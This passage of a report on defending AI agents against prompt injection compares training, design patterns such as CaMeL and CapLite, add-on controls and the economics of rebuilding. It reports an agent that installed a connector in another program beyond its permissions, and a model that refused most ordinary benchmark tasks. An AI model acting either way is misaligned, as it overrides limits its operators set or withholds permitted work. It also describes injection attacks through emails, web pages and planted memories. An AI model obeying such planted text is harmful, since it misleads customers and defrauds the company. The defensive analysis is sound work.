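The effect was small partly because few people took the lessons. Employees saw one only if they clicked, over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed 24% of them. The trial therefore measures the effect of running such a programme, which may be much smaller than the effect of paying attention to it. Employees who completed an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than others in the interactive groups. However, they chose to complete it and may already have been more careful.

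The compulsory annual course did no better. Employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it over a year ago. Everyone at the hospital had to take the course, so the comparison doesn't show how employees would have done without it.

Other trials are about as discouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that lessons of this kind didn't make them more resilient and could even make them more susceptible. Ho and colleagues report that a later trial Lain worked on, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit, but that people who got the lesson did no better than people who only got an email warning them about the consequences of failing again. So the reminder may matter more than the lesson itself.

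*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much more positive result, a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months. That figure describes a change over time, and the researchers concede that random allocation and statistical adjustment did not remove every other possible cause. Such a trend can be misleading. At the hospital's click rates, an employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in August would see clicks fall by 94% without training anyone.

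### What carries over to AI security

The phishing trials are most relevant to small decisions that employees make repeatedly, such as whether a support worker with a backlog pastes a complaint into a personal chatbot account, or whether a supervisor approves the agent's fortieth proposed refund of the day. As with phishing, the employees are busy, security isn't their main task, and a single lapse can do the damage. Another annual course will probably have a similarly small effect on these decisions.

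The developer, by contrast, connects the mailbox to the model once, with days to think about it, and a better design protects the company against every email that follows. She may also never have heard of prompt injection, whereas most office workers have heard of phishing, so her first hour of training could help far more than a nurse's tenth reminder about suspicious links. The hospital trial didn't test this kind of training, so it doesn't show that teaching developers about AI attacks is useless.

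There are also attacks that users can't learn to spot. EchoLeak required no click, and an employee can't see an instruction in white type on a white background.

A large company could run a trial with its developers by giving a course to a randomly chosen half of its development teams and, some months later, having testers attack the agents that both halves had built. Comparing the number of successful attacks would test all three steps, from learning to deployment.

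Training also can't quickly fix the lack of expertise that executives in Pentera's survey named as a barrier far more often than budget. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they knew about machine learning, but only about a third said they knew about security and 29% about attacks on models. Both surveys rely on self-reports, neither counts unfilled jobs, and the 2022 figures are old for this field. But the results suggest that many teams lack someone who understands both machine learning and security. An hour's course could teach such a team what prompt injection is, but probably wouldn't prepare it to rebuild an agent so that the part that reads email can't issue refunds.

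### The European literacy duty

European law requires some training, but less than it used to. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The duty applied from 2 February 2025, and national authorities were due to start supervising it on 3 August 2026, according to *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, a summary by the law firm Covington.

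A week before that date, the EU softened the duty. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the preamble, the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones. Another law firm's briefing, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes the new version as an obligation of means, which requires a company to make an effort but not to achieve a result. The regulation also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

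The duty still covers the retailer if it operates in the EU, because it applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. A short course for support staff on what the agent can and can't do might well be enough. The retailer could meet the duty in full without setting a limit on the refund tool. Penalties are also weak. Cabral (2025), writing before the amendment, pointed out that the Act itself set no fine for breaching Article 4, although authorities had other powers to enforce it.

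### Training or technical limits

The best argument for training is that people have to recognise a problem before they can fix it or ask for money to do so. A CISO who wants three months of developers' time to rebuild the support agent needs a finance director who understands why the spam filter isn't enough. Training may also have benefits that click rates don't measure. Lain and colleagues found that employees who reported suspicious emails could quickly reveal a new phishing campaign without creating too much work for the company. Similarly, a support worker who knows that an email can hijack the agent might report three odd refunds weeks before they appeared in the monthly figures. However, Ho and colleagues didn't study whether training improves reporting, so this benefit is unproven.

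Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical measures than on training. They mention hardware login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Both still work when an attacker has fooled the employee. A refund limit in the payment system has the same advantage.

These arguments mostly concern different groups of people. Hundreds of employees may use an agent, but only a few build it or decide what to spend on it, and those few have to understand the threat well enough to put limits in place. The evidence supports training this smaller group more than it supports adding another course for everyone, although this is partly an inference from phishing trials that did not test developers.

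A demonstration might persuade them better than a course. In the 2022 survey, organisations' defences were related to whether respondents had seen an AI system circumvented and whether they expected an attack. The retailer's security team could send its own agent a fake complaint containing a hidden instruction, then show the finance director the $60 refund the agent issued. If that led to a refund cap in the payment system, the cap would protect the company even when support staff forgot their training.

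## What tests show about redesigning AI agents

A refund cap limits how much one malicious email can cost, but the support agent can still treat a stranger's text as instructions. Researchers who call for redesign want to remove that weakness or make it harmless, and they have built and tested several redesigned agents. These agents usually resist the fixed sets of attacks that researchers try on them, but they complete fewer tasks. The loss ranges from a few percentage points to more than half of what the agent could do before.

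### Why a filter has to guess

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a command into a form field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs a name as a command. A language model, however, receives instructions and data in the same text. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, call the flaw structural because models cannot perfectly tell instructions from data.

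A filter in front of the model has the same problem. "The warehouse has inspected my return, so please refund the full price" could come from an honest customer or a thief, and the filter can check only the wording. If it catches 99% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of honest emails, a retailer that gets 10,000 emails a day would block about 100 honest ones. An attacker who sent 100 sufficiently different versions of an attack could expect one to get through. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes defences as fragile when they rely on recognising attacks, citing tests in which attackers adapted to each defence.

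### Six ways to build an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that some attacks will fool the model. Their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes six patterns for building agents so that these attacks do little harm. The patterns follow, to different degrees, the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

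The strictest design is the action selector. The model translates a request into an action from a fixed list and never receives the results, so nothing in them can influence it.

In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data. If an employee asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add another step, but it can change what the email says.

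Map-reduce suits tasks that involve many documents. For example, to find this month's invoices, the agent starts a separate copy of the model for each file and lets each copy answer only yes or no. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

The dual LLM pattern uses two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text without access to tools, and its answer goes into a variable that the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading. Code-then-execute extends this pattern by having the privileged model write a complete program before anything runs.

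Context minimisation deals with attacks in the user's own message. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give him a huge discount. The system turns his request into a database query, then deletes his message before the model writes a reply from the query's result.

All six patterns limit the agent to some of the tasks a user might ask for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyze ten example applications but do not run trials, so their security claims rest on reasoning about each design.

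### The support agent, rebuilt

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation for a furniture retailer's customer service chatbot, one of the ten examples. The support agent that issues refunds could work much the same way.

The customer logs in, because anyone can forge a sender's address. The model reads her message without access to any tools and returns an order number and one label from a short list, such as "where is my order", "return an item", "cancel an order" or "something else". Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and runs the routine for that label. For a return, the code looks for the warehouse's own record of the item, takes the amount from the order, and passes anything above $50 to a person. Finally, the model writes the reply from the routine's result alone, without seeing the customer's message again.

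| What the attacker's text asks for | Present agent | Rebuilt agent |
|---|---|---|
| A full refund, because the warehouse has supposedly inspected the return | May pay, up to any cap | Pays only if the warehouse's record confirms it |
| Another customer's address | May look it up and send it | Has no routine that accepts another customer's order |
| A refund, in text planted on a courier's tracking page | May read the page and pay | Never shows the page to the model; code copies only the delivery status |
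| Cancellation of an order | May cancel any order it can reach | May cancel the logged-in customer's own order |

The last row shows a remaining weakness. An attacker could trick a customer into pasting text that makes the model choose the wrong label, and the customer might lose her order. A confirmation button would prevent most of these losses.

The retailer also loses some of the agent's useful work. The present agent can handle a customer who writes that her lamp arrived broken, that she would accept a partial refund, and that any replacement must reach her sister by Friday. In the redesign, no single label covers that message, so it goes to "something else" and a member of staff answers it. The same happens when the right answer depends on a courier's note, or when customers start asking about a problem nobody foresaw. The developers can add labels and routines, but each one takes work,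 and until they are added the agent can't improvise an answer.

Much of the new protection comes from ordinary checks against the company's own records. The retailer could add some of these to the present agent, starting with the warehouse check. The redesign goes further by leaving the model no other tools through which an email could get around the checks. The redesigned system would probably also be cheap to run, because the model reads each message once and writes one reply, while the present agent may go through several rounds of tool calls.

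### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the fullest redesign of this kind. It is meant for agents whose requests are too varied for anyone to write all the routines in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a concrete form of the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request and a description of the tools, writes a program. A special interpreter then runs the program and calls a quarantined model whenever a step involves reading untrusted text.

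Suppose a supervisor at the retailer tells an assistant to refund the customer for the broken item in order 4471. The privileged model might write this:

```
complaint = read_complaint(order=4471)
item = quarantined_model("Which item is broken?", complaint)
price = price_paid(order=4471, item=item)
refund(order=4471, amount=price)
```

If the complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund order 5120 as well, the program won't issue that refund, because it has no line for it and the model that wrote it never received the complaint. Outside data can't add steps to the program, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity, but it can affect which existing branch runs.

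The complaint can still corrupt a value, perhaps by causing the quarantined model to identify the broken item as the $900 sofa instead of the $60 lamp. The program would then refund $900. CaMeL's second layer is meant for such cases. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks the company's policies before each tool call. One policy might require approval for any refund that depends on a customer's text. But someone has to write these policies, and a strict one would also interrupt legitimate refunds.

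CaMeL also assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy, so it suits the tools that the retailer's own staff use better than it suits the public support agent, which reads strangers' email. The assumption is reasonable for the supervisor. But if the retailer treated a customer's email as the request, CaMeL would give an attacker's words directly to the privileged model. The company therefore has to supply the public agent's plan itself, which results in something like the fixed routines.

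### What CaMeL costs

The most favourable result comes from CaMeL's original test on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, chat, banking and travel. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports that the agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

Later tests found larger losses. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five commercial models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with a lead agent delegating to four specialist agents. In *CapLite* (2026), Xu, Liu and Nakayama ran AgentDojo on 15 models that anyone can download, 13 of them small enough for local use. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, measured running time and tokens, the pieces of text that providers usually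 charge for.

| Test of CaMeL | Effect on completed tasks | Computing, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, cited by Tallam | 84% to 77% | – |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, all five models | 21.6 points lower | – |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, two strongest models | 13.4 points lower | – |
| Xu and colleagues, 15 mostly small models | 59.4% to 24.9% | 3.3 times the tokens |
| Foerster and colleagues, screen-operating agents | Kept up to 57% of performance | 1.88 times the tokens |
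| *AttriGuard*, a Gemini model | – | About 12 times the tokens, 14 times the running time |

The planning model's ability explains much of the variation. The original test and the one by Xu and colleagues both used AgentDojo, yet the loss was 7 points in one and 34.5 in the other. Small models often can't write a working program. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of attempts ended without a program that would run, and with one model 68% did. Each failure also led to repair attempts, which used more tokens. Among commercial models, the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, lost less than the average. Better models will probably reduce the loss further.

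They may not remove it, because Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most of the failed tasks to the design. The privileged model has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that finds an order split into two deliveries can decide to look up the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already covers that case. In some trials, a specialist agent couldn't find the requested data and returned figures for a similar machine or period, and the program continued without catching the error.

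The 57% figure for screen-operating agents counts a task as solved if any of the protected agent's five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the agent solved 28%. Both figures refer to 109 tasks in Claude Sonnet 4.5's set, apparently those it had solved without protection. A company can't usually take the best of five attempts, because it doesn't know which one was right and may not be able to undo the others, which could leave it with duplicate delivery bookings, for example.

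The figures for computing overhead also come from different set-ups. *AttriGuard* timed agents under attack. On a Gemini model, CaMeL took 165 seconds and the unprotected agent took 11. On a Llama model, they took 105 and 14 seconds. An extra minute or two hardly matters for an email that would otherwise wait until morning, but it is too long for a live chat.

Before CaMeL can run, companies also have to describe exactly what each of their tools returns, because the privileged model writes the code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both sets of tasks they used, which they call a modest, one-time job. It may be a bigger job at a company whose internal tools have grown for 20 years without documentation.

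### What the strongest models gain

To test security, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each model. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without protection, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Fable 5, and none against GPT-5.5. On these numbers, a company using GPT-5.5 with CaMeL would get fewer tasks completed and no measurable improvement in security.

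That is the best empirical argument against redesign, but it depends on the attacks in the test, which were fixed texts. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a large public contest with adapting attackers found attacks that worked against every leading model. No successes in 949 trials is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. An attacker who finds one email that works can send it again from another account, so the average success rate across many different emails is a poor guide to the eventual loss. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is.

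Fable 5's low rate is harder to interpret because the model refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when there was no attack. The researchers suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks. An agent that refuses to start a task is hard to hijack, so the refusals may account for some of Fable 5's resistance.

### Where redesigned agents still fail

Official guidance recommends separate agents for separate functions. For the support agent, the obvious split is to have one agent read email and another issue refunds. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this can fail even if CaMeL protects both agents. In their demonstration, a user asked a team of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and one applicant's record contained a hidden instruction. The database agent and the lead agent handled the record as untrusted data, but the lead agent then pasted the summary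 into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well as the colleague.

The proposed remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and has the interpreter block any instruction that contains outside data. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models. Completion of the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. A team that splits its agent without separating the channels does much of the work of a redesign but doesn't get this protection.

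Other attacks feed the program false information without changing the program itself. Foerster and colleagues put fake cookie notices into advertisements, and the screen-operating agent clicked on them because its plan included closing cookie notices. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) examines false entries in an agent's long-term memory, which the agent may treat as true. If the support agent kept notes, a customer could plant one saying that the shop always waives return postage. The agent could then follow its plan exactly at every later step and still give the wrong answer.

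Redesign can also fail in a setting it doesn't suit. *INFUSE* (2026) reports tests of two system-level controls on agents that work through a computer's command line. One followed CaMeL and the other was Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy. Across five models, neither produced a clear drop in successful attacks, and Progent cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured. The results apply only to these adaptations, and with 200 trials for each model and control, the tests could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, they suggest that a design may lose its protection when a team moves it to a different kind of agent. A command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a list of permitted tools probably restricts it very little.

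A design's details matter as much as its general idea. Progent has the agent's own model write the policy meant to restrain the agent. In tests by Xu and colleagues, those policies let attacks through on 14 of 15 models. CaMeL's weaker programs mostly failed to run, which left the task unfinished but also stopped the attack. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, ordinary code controls which actions are allowed. Before reading any outside data, the model has to name every action that will change something. The code then checks that each recipient, amount or account number appears in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. CapLite also used 39% fewer tokens than the unprotected agent, so a redesign doesn't have to cost more to run. But it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% for the unprotected agent.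 It would also stop the supervisor's refund and ask for confirmation, because she didn't state the amount. Nobody answered such questions in the tests, so each one counted as a failure. A real supervisor could answer them and would get somewhat better results.

### Adding controls to existing agents

The alternative is to rely on add-on controls. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) tested whether a company could package such controls so that every developer gets them with one command. A harness is the software around an AI model that turns it into an agent. Gore's package, SHarD, adds three controls to an open-source harness called Pi. A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach, a scanner checks agent skills before installation, and a rule blocks commands that delete files. SHarD needed seven new files, one changed file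 and no changes to Pi's core code.

Gore ran 23 tests on Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, with and without added controls, and then on Pi and SHarD. A pass counted as one point and a mixed result as half a point. Added controls raised the scores of all three existing tools, from 60.9% to 87.0% for Claude Code, from 45.7% to 69.6% for Codex, and from 52.3% to 78.3% for Pi with SHarD's controls.

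The gains also come from basic checks by one researcher, which tested whether each control worked at all rather than how well it would withstand a determined attacker. The percentages make the test look larger than it was. Only two of the 23 tests appear to have covered the limits on tools, so one more pass would have raised that score from 50% to 100%. SHarD scored 44% on the nine tests of malicious content, which included hidden instructions, and its adjusted score of 100% leaves those tests out.

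Gore had dropped content filters by then. The commercial filter he tried first made no difference to either agent's score and reacted in only one of the nine tests designed for it. It also wrongly flagged the skill scanner as an attack and stopped it from working. Gore calls the resulting overhead prohibitive. He evidently means the work of making the filter compatible with other controls, since *AttriGuard* found that agents with this type of filter ran about as fast as agents with no defence, and sometimes faster.

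The remaining controls had problems too. Scanning a skill took about two to eight minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for the same tests without a scanner. That delay is acceptable for a skill, which a developer installs once. The sandbox's network filter conflicted with one already built into Codex, and Gore couldn't get both to run. The rule against deleting files covers only commands that pass through one tool, so an agent could delete a file another way.

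The evidence is strongest for the sandbox. During one test of unprotected Pi, Gore asked the agent to install a malicious tool connector, which Pi doesn't support. The agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the connector there. A sandbox that kept the agent out of other programs' folders would have prevented this regardless of the model's output.

A sandbox would help the support agent less. It can stop the agent from contacting an unknown server, but the retailer has to let the agent reach the payment system, and a fraudulent refund uses the same route as an honest one. SHarD's results concern coding agents on developers' own computers, where the main danger is access to files and commands that the task doesn't need. The results support using add-on controls against that danger, but they are much weaker evidence that such controls would work for an agent that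 can do harm through the tools its job requires.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the choice in similar terms. Defences in the prompt or the model need little or no change to the agent, but they cannot control what happens after an attack gets past them. Redesigns give stronger guarantees because they restrict the agent's behaviour directly.

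### Whether the shortage is of defences or of ways to use them

If strong designs have existed since 2025, a lack of inventions may not be holding companies back. Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 academic reviews of AI security and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, he concludes that the field should reward work on defences more. He also raises the objection that more papers would not help, because defences fail for other reasons: they are hard to integrate into real systems, reduce performance, add delay or cost, or require changes to hardware and working practices.

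Zhang accepts that this may be right in some areas. But he argues that if defences are hard to put to use, that is another reason to support public work on them, because outsiders can't learn what works from protections that exist only inside companies. He also points out that researchers can show in a laboratory that an attack works, but making a product robust is an industrial job that universities are badly placed to do.

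His examples mostly concern older problems, such as stealing a model by measuring a chip's physical signals, so applying his argument to agents requires some inference. The tests of agents support much of it. CaMeL's code is public, but using it requires documented tools, written policies and a capable model. None of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues reviewed had trust labels. Gore's experience shows that add-on controls can also be hard to integrate, even when a single researcher sets them up on one computer.

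But the designs are also unfinished. A company that runs small models on its own hardware, or whose agents work through a command line, can't solve its problem by integrating CaMeL more skilfully. CapLite is one new invention that made protection cheaper to run. By contrast, a competent developer could have written the support agent's fixed routines years ago. For those, the retailer lacks developers' time and a decision about which requests to automate.

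### Adopting a redesign in stages

A company doesn't have to rebuild everything at once. Tallam proposes an architecture in which a central policy engine decides what an agent may do, and existing systems for networks, identity, devices and data enforce the decision. The engine can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system records what happened. Tallam suggests that companies that already have agents adopt the architecture in three stages.

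In the first stage, the engine checks each action just before it takes effect. Every agent platform allows this, because the agent has to call a tool at that point. The retailer would put the check between the agent and the payment system, so it would effectively be an add-on control. In the second stage, the engine also checks what data the agent may retrieve, which tools it chooses and what values it passes to them. It could then limit each lookup to one customer's orders. In the third stage, the engine examines the whole plan before any step runs. Tallam considers this the most valuable point to check, but few platforms let outside software see the plan.

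Tallam gives the example of a support agent that issues refunds. If the company requires approval for refunds above $50, an attacker might get the agent to issue six credits of $45, or to make a change to the customer's account that is worth money. Tallam would require approval for anything that pays out value, whichever tool the agent uses. Read literally, this rule would require a person to approve even a $5 credit. A running total for each customer would probably serve the retailer better, and the payment system could keep one without the rest of Tallam's architecture.

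Tallam tested only the core of the policy engine, using simulated agents and simulated company systems. In 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, no agent ended up with more authority than the one that had delegated to it. Average decision times ranged from about 5 to 15 microseconds, too short for anyone to notice. The engine also responded as intended when Tallam replayed some of the example attacks. These results show that the rules are consistent and quick to apply, but not whether the engine would stop real attacks on a working agent. Tallam describes a full test of that kind as future work.

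The three stages are also only a proposal. No company has reported following them, and nobody has measured how much protection each stage adds or how many tasks it stops the agent from completing. Tallam expects the hardest part to be organisational, because a company has to write down separations and approvals that have existed only as habits. At the retailer, experienced support staff may know that a second refund to the same address within a week should be checked, but the policy engine can't apply that rule until somebody writes it down.

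## Why organisations put off rebuilding their systems

The retailer's developers already have the skills to rebuild the support agent around fixed routines, but somebody has to decide that the work is worth the money and disruption. Economists and sociologists studied such decisions long before AI agents existed, and their theories suggest several reasons why a company might keep a weak system. The theories can all be partly true, but they differ on which companies will rebuild and what would make the others follow.

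### How much security is worth buying

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) start from the idea that a company should stop spending on security when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss. In their model, a system's vulnerability, *v*, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more. The potential loss, *L*, is the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks, so the expected loss without further spending is *vL*.

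Spending an amount *z* lowers the probability that an attack succeeds. In a simple version of the model, it falls from *v* to

*v* / (1 + *az*)

where *a* measures how much each dollar achieves. Gordon and Loeb use *a* = 0.00001 in a numerical example. With that value, the first $100,000 halves the probability, but the second $100,000 only takes it from a half to a third of its original level. The company's total cost is its spending plus the loss it still expects, or *z* + *vL* / (1 + *az*). This total is lowest when

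*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1) / *a*

Suppose someone is certain to attack the support agent this year, the attack has a 20% chance of success, and a successful attack would cost the retailer $5 million in stolen refunds, investigations, fines and lost customers. The expected loss is $1 million, *avL* is 10, and the best amount to spend is about $216,000. That might pay for a refund cap, a separate account for the agent, better logs and a filter. Suppose also that a full rebuild would bring total spending to $600,000.

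| | Chance of a successful attack | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing more | 20% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Spend $216,000 | 6.3% | $316,000 | $532,000 |
| Rebuild for $600,000 | 2.9% | $143,000 | $743,000 |

The rebuild would cost another $384,000 and save about $173,000, so the retailer does better to stop after spending $216,000. This holds even if the rebuild works better than the formula predicts, because a perfect rebuild could save only the remaining $316,000.

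Rebuilding is worth the money if the agent can read every customer's records and approve large refunds. If an attack has a 60% chance of success and would cause a loss of $20 million, raising spending from $216,000 to $600,000 cuts the expected loss by about $2.1 million. The best spend is then about $995,000, more than the price of the rebuild. At these prices, the extra spending saves more than it costs once the expected loss before any spending exceeds about $2.2 million. The model therefore predicts that companies will rebuild their most dangerous agents and use only add-on controls for the rest.

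The paper's best-known result is that, for two broad families of formulas, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. In the retailer's first case it is 22%. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) reports that mathematicians have since extended the result to many other formulas, while other researchers have found cases where it fails. The 37% figure is a ceiling and is little help in deciding what a particular company should spend.

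One of the two families also implies, oddly, that very vulnerable systems are too expensive to be worth protecting. In Gordon and Loeb's example, with a loss of $400,000, a company should spend money only if the vulnerability is between roughly 10% and 70%. A CISO could use this to defend leaving a very vulnerable agent as it is. But the model doesn't include the option of switching the agent off, which might well be the cheapest protection.

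### Where the model fits badly

Gordon and Loeb's formula is based on the assumption that every extra dollar helps a little. They acknowledge that real purchases often have to be made in large blocks, as redesigns do, and that a large enough fixed cost would rule out any investment. A retailer that runs out of money halfway through separating the part of its system that reads email from the part that pays refunds may have spent $300,000 and gained almost nothing.

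The model also covers only one period, but a rebuilt agent keeps working after that. If the same threat returned every year and neither option needed upkeep, the extra $384,000 would pay for itself in a little over two years. But redesigned agents usually complete fewer tasks. If the retailer had to spend another $100,000 a year on staff to answer the emails the new agent couldn't handle, the rebuild would take more than five years to pay off.

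A bigger practical problem is that nobody knows *v* or *L* for a support agent. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to find the probabilities. A CISO might think that an attack has a 5% to 60% chance of success and would cost $1 million to $20 million. Her expected loss is then between $50,000 and $12 million, and she can justify either decision with figures from those ranges. Better records would narrow the ranges, but most organisations in the IANS survey didn't log and monitor prompts.

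Gordon and Loeb also hold the probability of an attack constant, though attackers choose their targets. If competing shops rebuild their agents and this one doesn't, thieves will probably target it more often. The model also assumes that a company considers a certain loss of $200,000 and a 1% chance of losing $20 million equally bad. A small retailer that a $20 million loss would bankrupt should pay more than the formula gives, and Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for this reason. The model doesn't cover an investment that protects several systems at once either. If the retailer could reuse its routines for a warranty agent and a delivery agent, the benefit from each agent would have to cover only part of the cost.

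### Losses that fall on other people

*L* also includes only what the company itself loses. In their 2006 review *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't suffer from the failure. In their main example, card fraud, American banks generally had to refund a disputed transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks mostly got away with claiming that their cash machines were secure and the customer must be mistaken. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff becoming careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

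The two countries differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of liability. It does show that a large security budget is weak evidence of good security. A company that cites its AI security spending in a survey may also be spending heavily without having good security.

The support agent can cause losses of both kinds. The retailer pays for a fraudulent refund. If the agent sends a customer's address to a stalker, most of the harm falls on the customer. The theory therefore predicts that companies will cap refunds sooner than they limit which customer records an agent can read, even when the second risk is more serious. No survey so far has compared the two.

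Moore and Anderson (2011) give the similar example of banks, which encourage customers to bank online because it saves the cost of branches, even though customers bear some of the resulting fraud costs. A retailer that replaces support staff with an AI agent likewise saves on wages but shares the risk with everyone whose data is in its order database.

The Gordon–Loeb model can show how much this matters. In the earlier example, the agent had a 20% chance of being successfully attacked, which would cost the retailer $5 million. If customers would lose another $10 million that nobody repays, raising spending from $216,000 to the $600,000 needed for the rebuild reduces total expected losses by about $520,000, which is more than the extra $384,000 spent. But only $173,000 of that reduction goes to the retailer, so a retailer that considers only its own accounts still refuses, which is sound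 for its shareholders but leaves the retailer and its customers worse off overall.

Including outside losses justifies only a limited increase in spending. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, show that the socially best investment rises by at most 37% of the expected outside loss. In this example, the expected outside loss is $2 million, so the limit is about $740,000. The actual increase is about $232,000, from $216,000 to about $448,000.

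Companies do bear some of these losses. A leak can lead to fines under data protection law, compensation claims and lost customers, and the $5 million estimate should already include them. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) used legal cases to gauge the size of losses to others and how far the law makes companies pay for them. This approach could work for AI agents once enough cases exist.

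Suppliers may also have weak incentives to rebuild. Anderson and Moore compare the software market to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for quality, so sellers of good cars leave. Buyers of an agent product can watch it answer customers, but they can't easily see whether hostile text could take it over. A supplier that spent a year adding trust labels might have trouble charging for them, which could help explain why none of the 21 products Wang and colleagues reviewed had such labels.

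Some security technology also benefits its first users very little. Anderson and Moore cite more secure versions of core internet protocols, which may never spread if every organisation waits for the others. SSH and IPsec, which did spread, protected a company's own traffic from the start. The rebuilt support agent would also benefit an early adopter, since its fixed routines protect the retailer even if no other shop has them. Trust labels that had to stay attached to a courier's data as it moved between companies would be harder to introduce.

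### Why old systems resist change

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed a theory of structural inertia. In their theory, customers, investors and regulators favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. This requires an organisation to repeat the same routines every day, which makes it hard to change. Organisations that survive therefore tend to be inert. When an organisation changes a core feature, such as its main technology, it disrupts these routines and is more likely to fail for a while, even if the new arrangement would eventually be better.

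On this theory, a company may put off a rebuild that would pay for itself. Suppose all the retailer's internal tools share one database account. The developers have to split that account to restrict what the support agent can look up. Splitting it breaks the nightly billing job, the weekly refund report and an undocumented spreadsheet that someone in finance built in 2014. Each repair takes time from people who have other work, and customers notice if refunds stop for a day.

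The agent may be only a few months old, so most of the inertia is in the systems it connects to. Hannan and Freeman's theory therefore predicts that a company will follow the guidance when it builds a new, self-contained agent, but will barely change an agent that depends on old databases. It also predicts slower change at older and larger companies, even though they have more money. The Australian infrastructure operator with databases from the 1980s fits this description.

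But companies do rebuild when a product needs it. Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) analysed 138 conference talks by practitioners about how organisations adopt AI agents, recorded between September 2024 and September 2025, in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*. Teams tended to extend an existing system when they could plug agents into it through standard interfaces, and to start afresh when it couldn't support planning or highly autonomous work. Speakers also reported that senior leaders often encouraged them to restructure products around agents.

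These talks suggest that companies can restructure their systems. Some find the time when the result is a new capability, so a refusal to do similar work for security may partly reflect priorities. But the evidence is indirect, because the talks covered agent development in general, and people who give conference talks are more likely to have a success to describe. An AI model extracted the findings from the transcripts, three other models checked them, and two of the researchers then reviewed the results.

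### Policies kept apart from daily work

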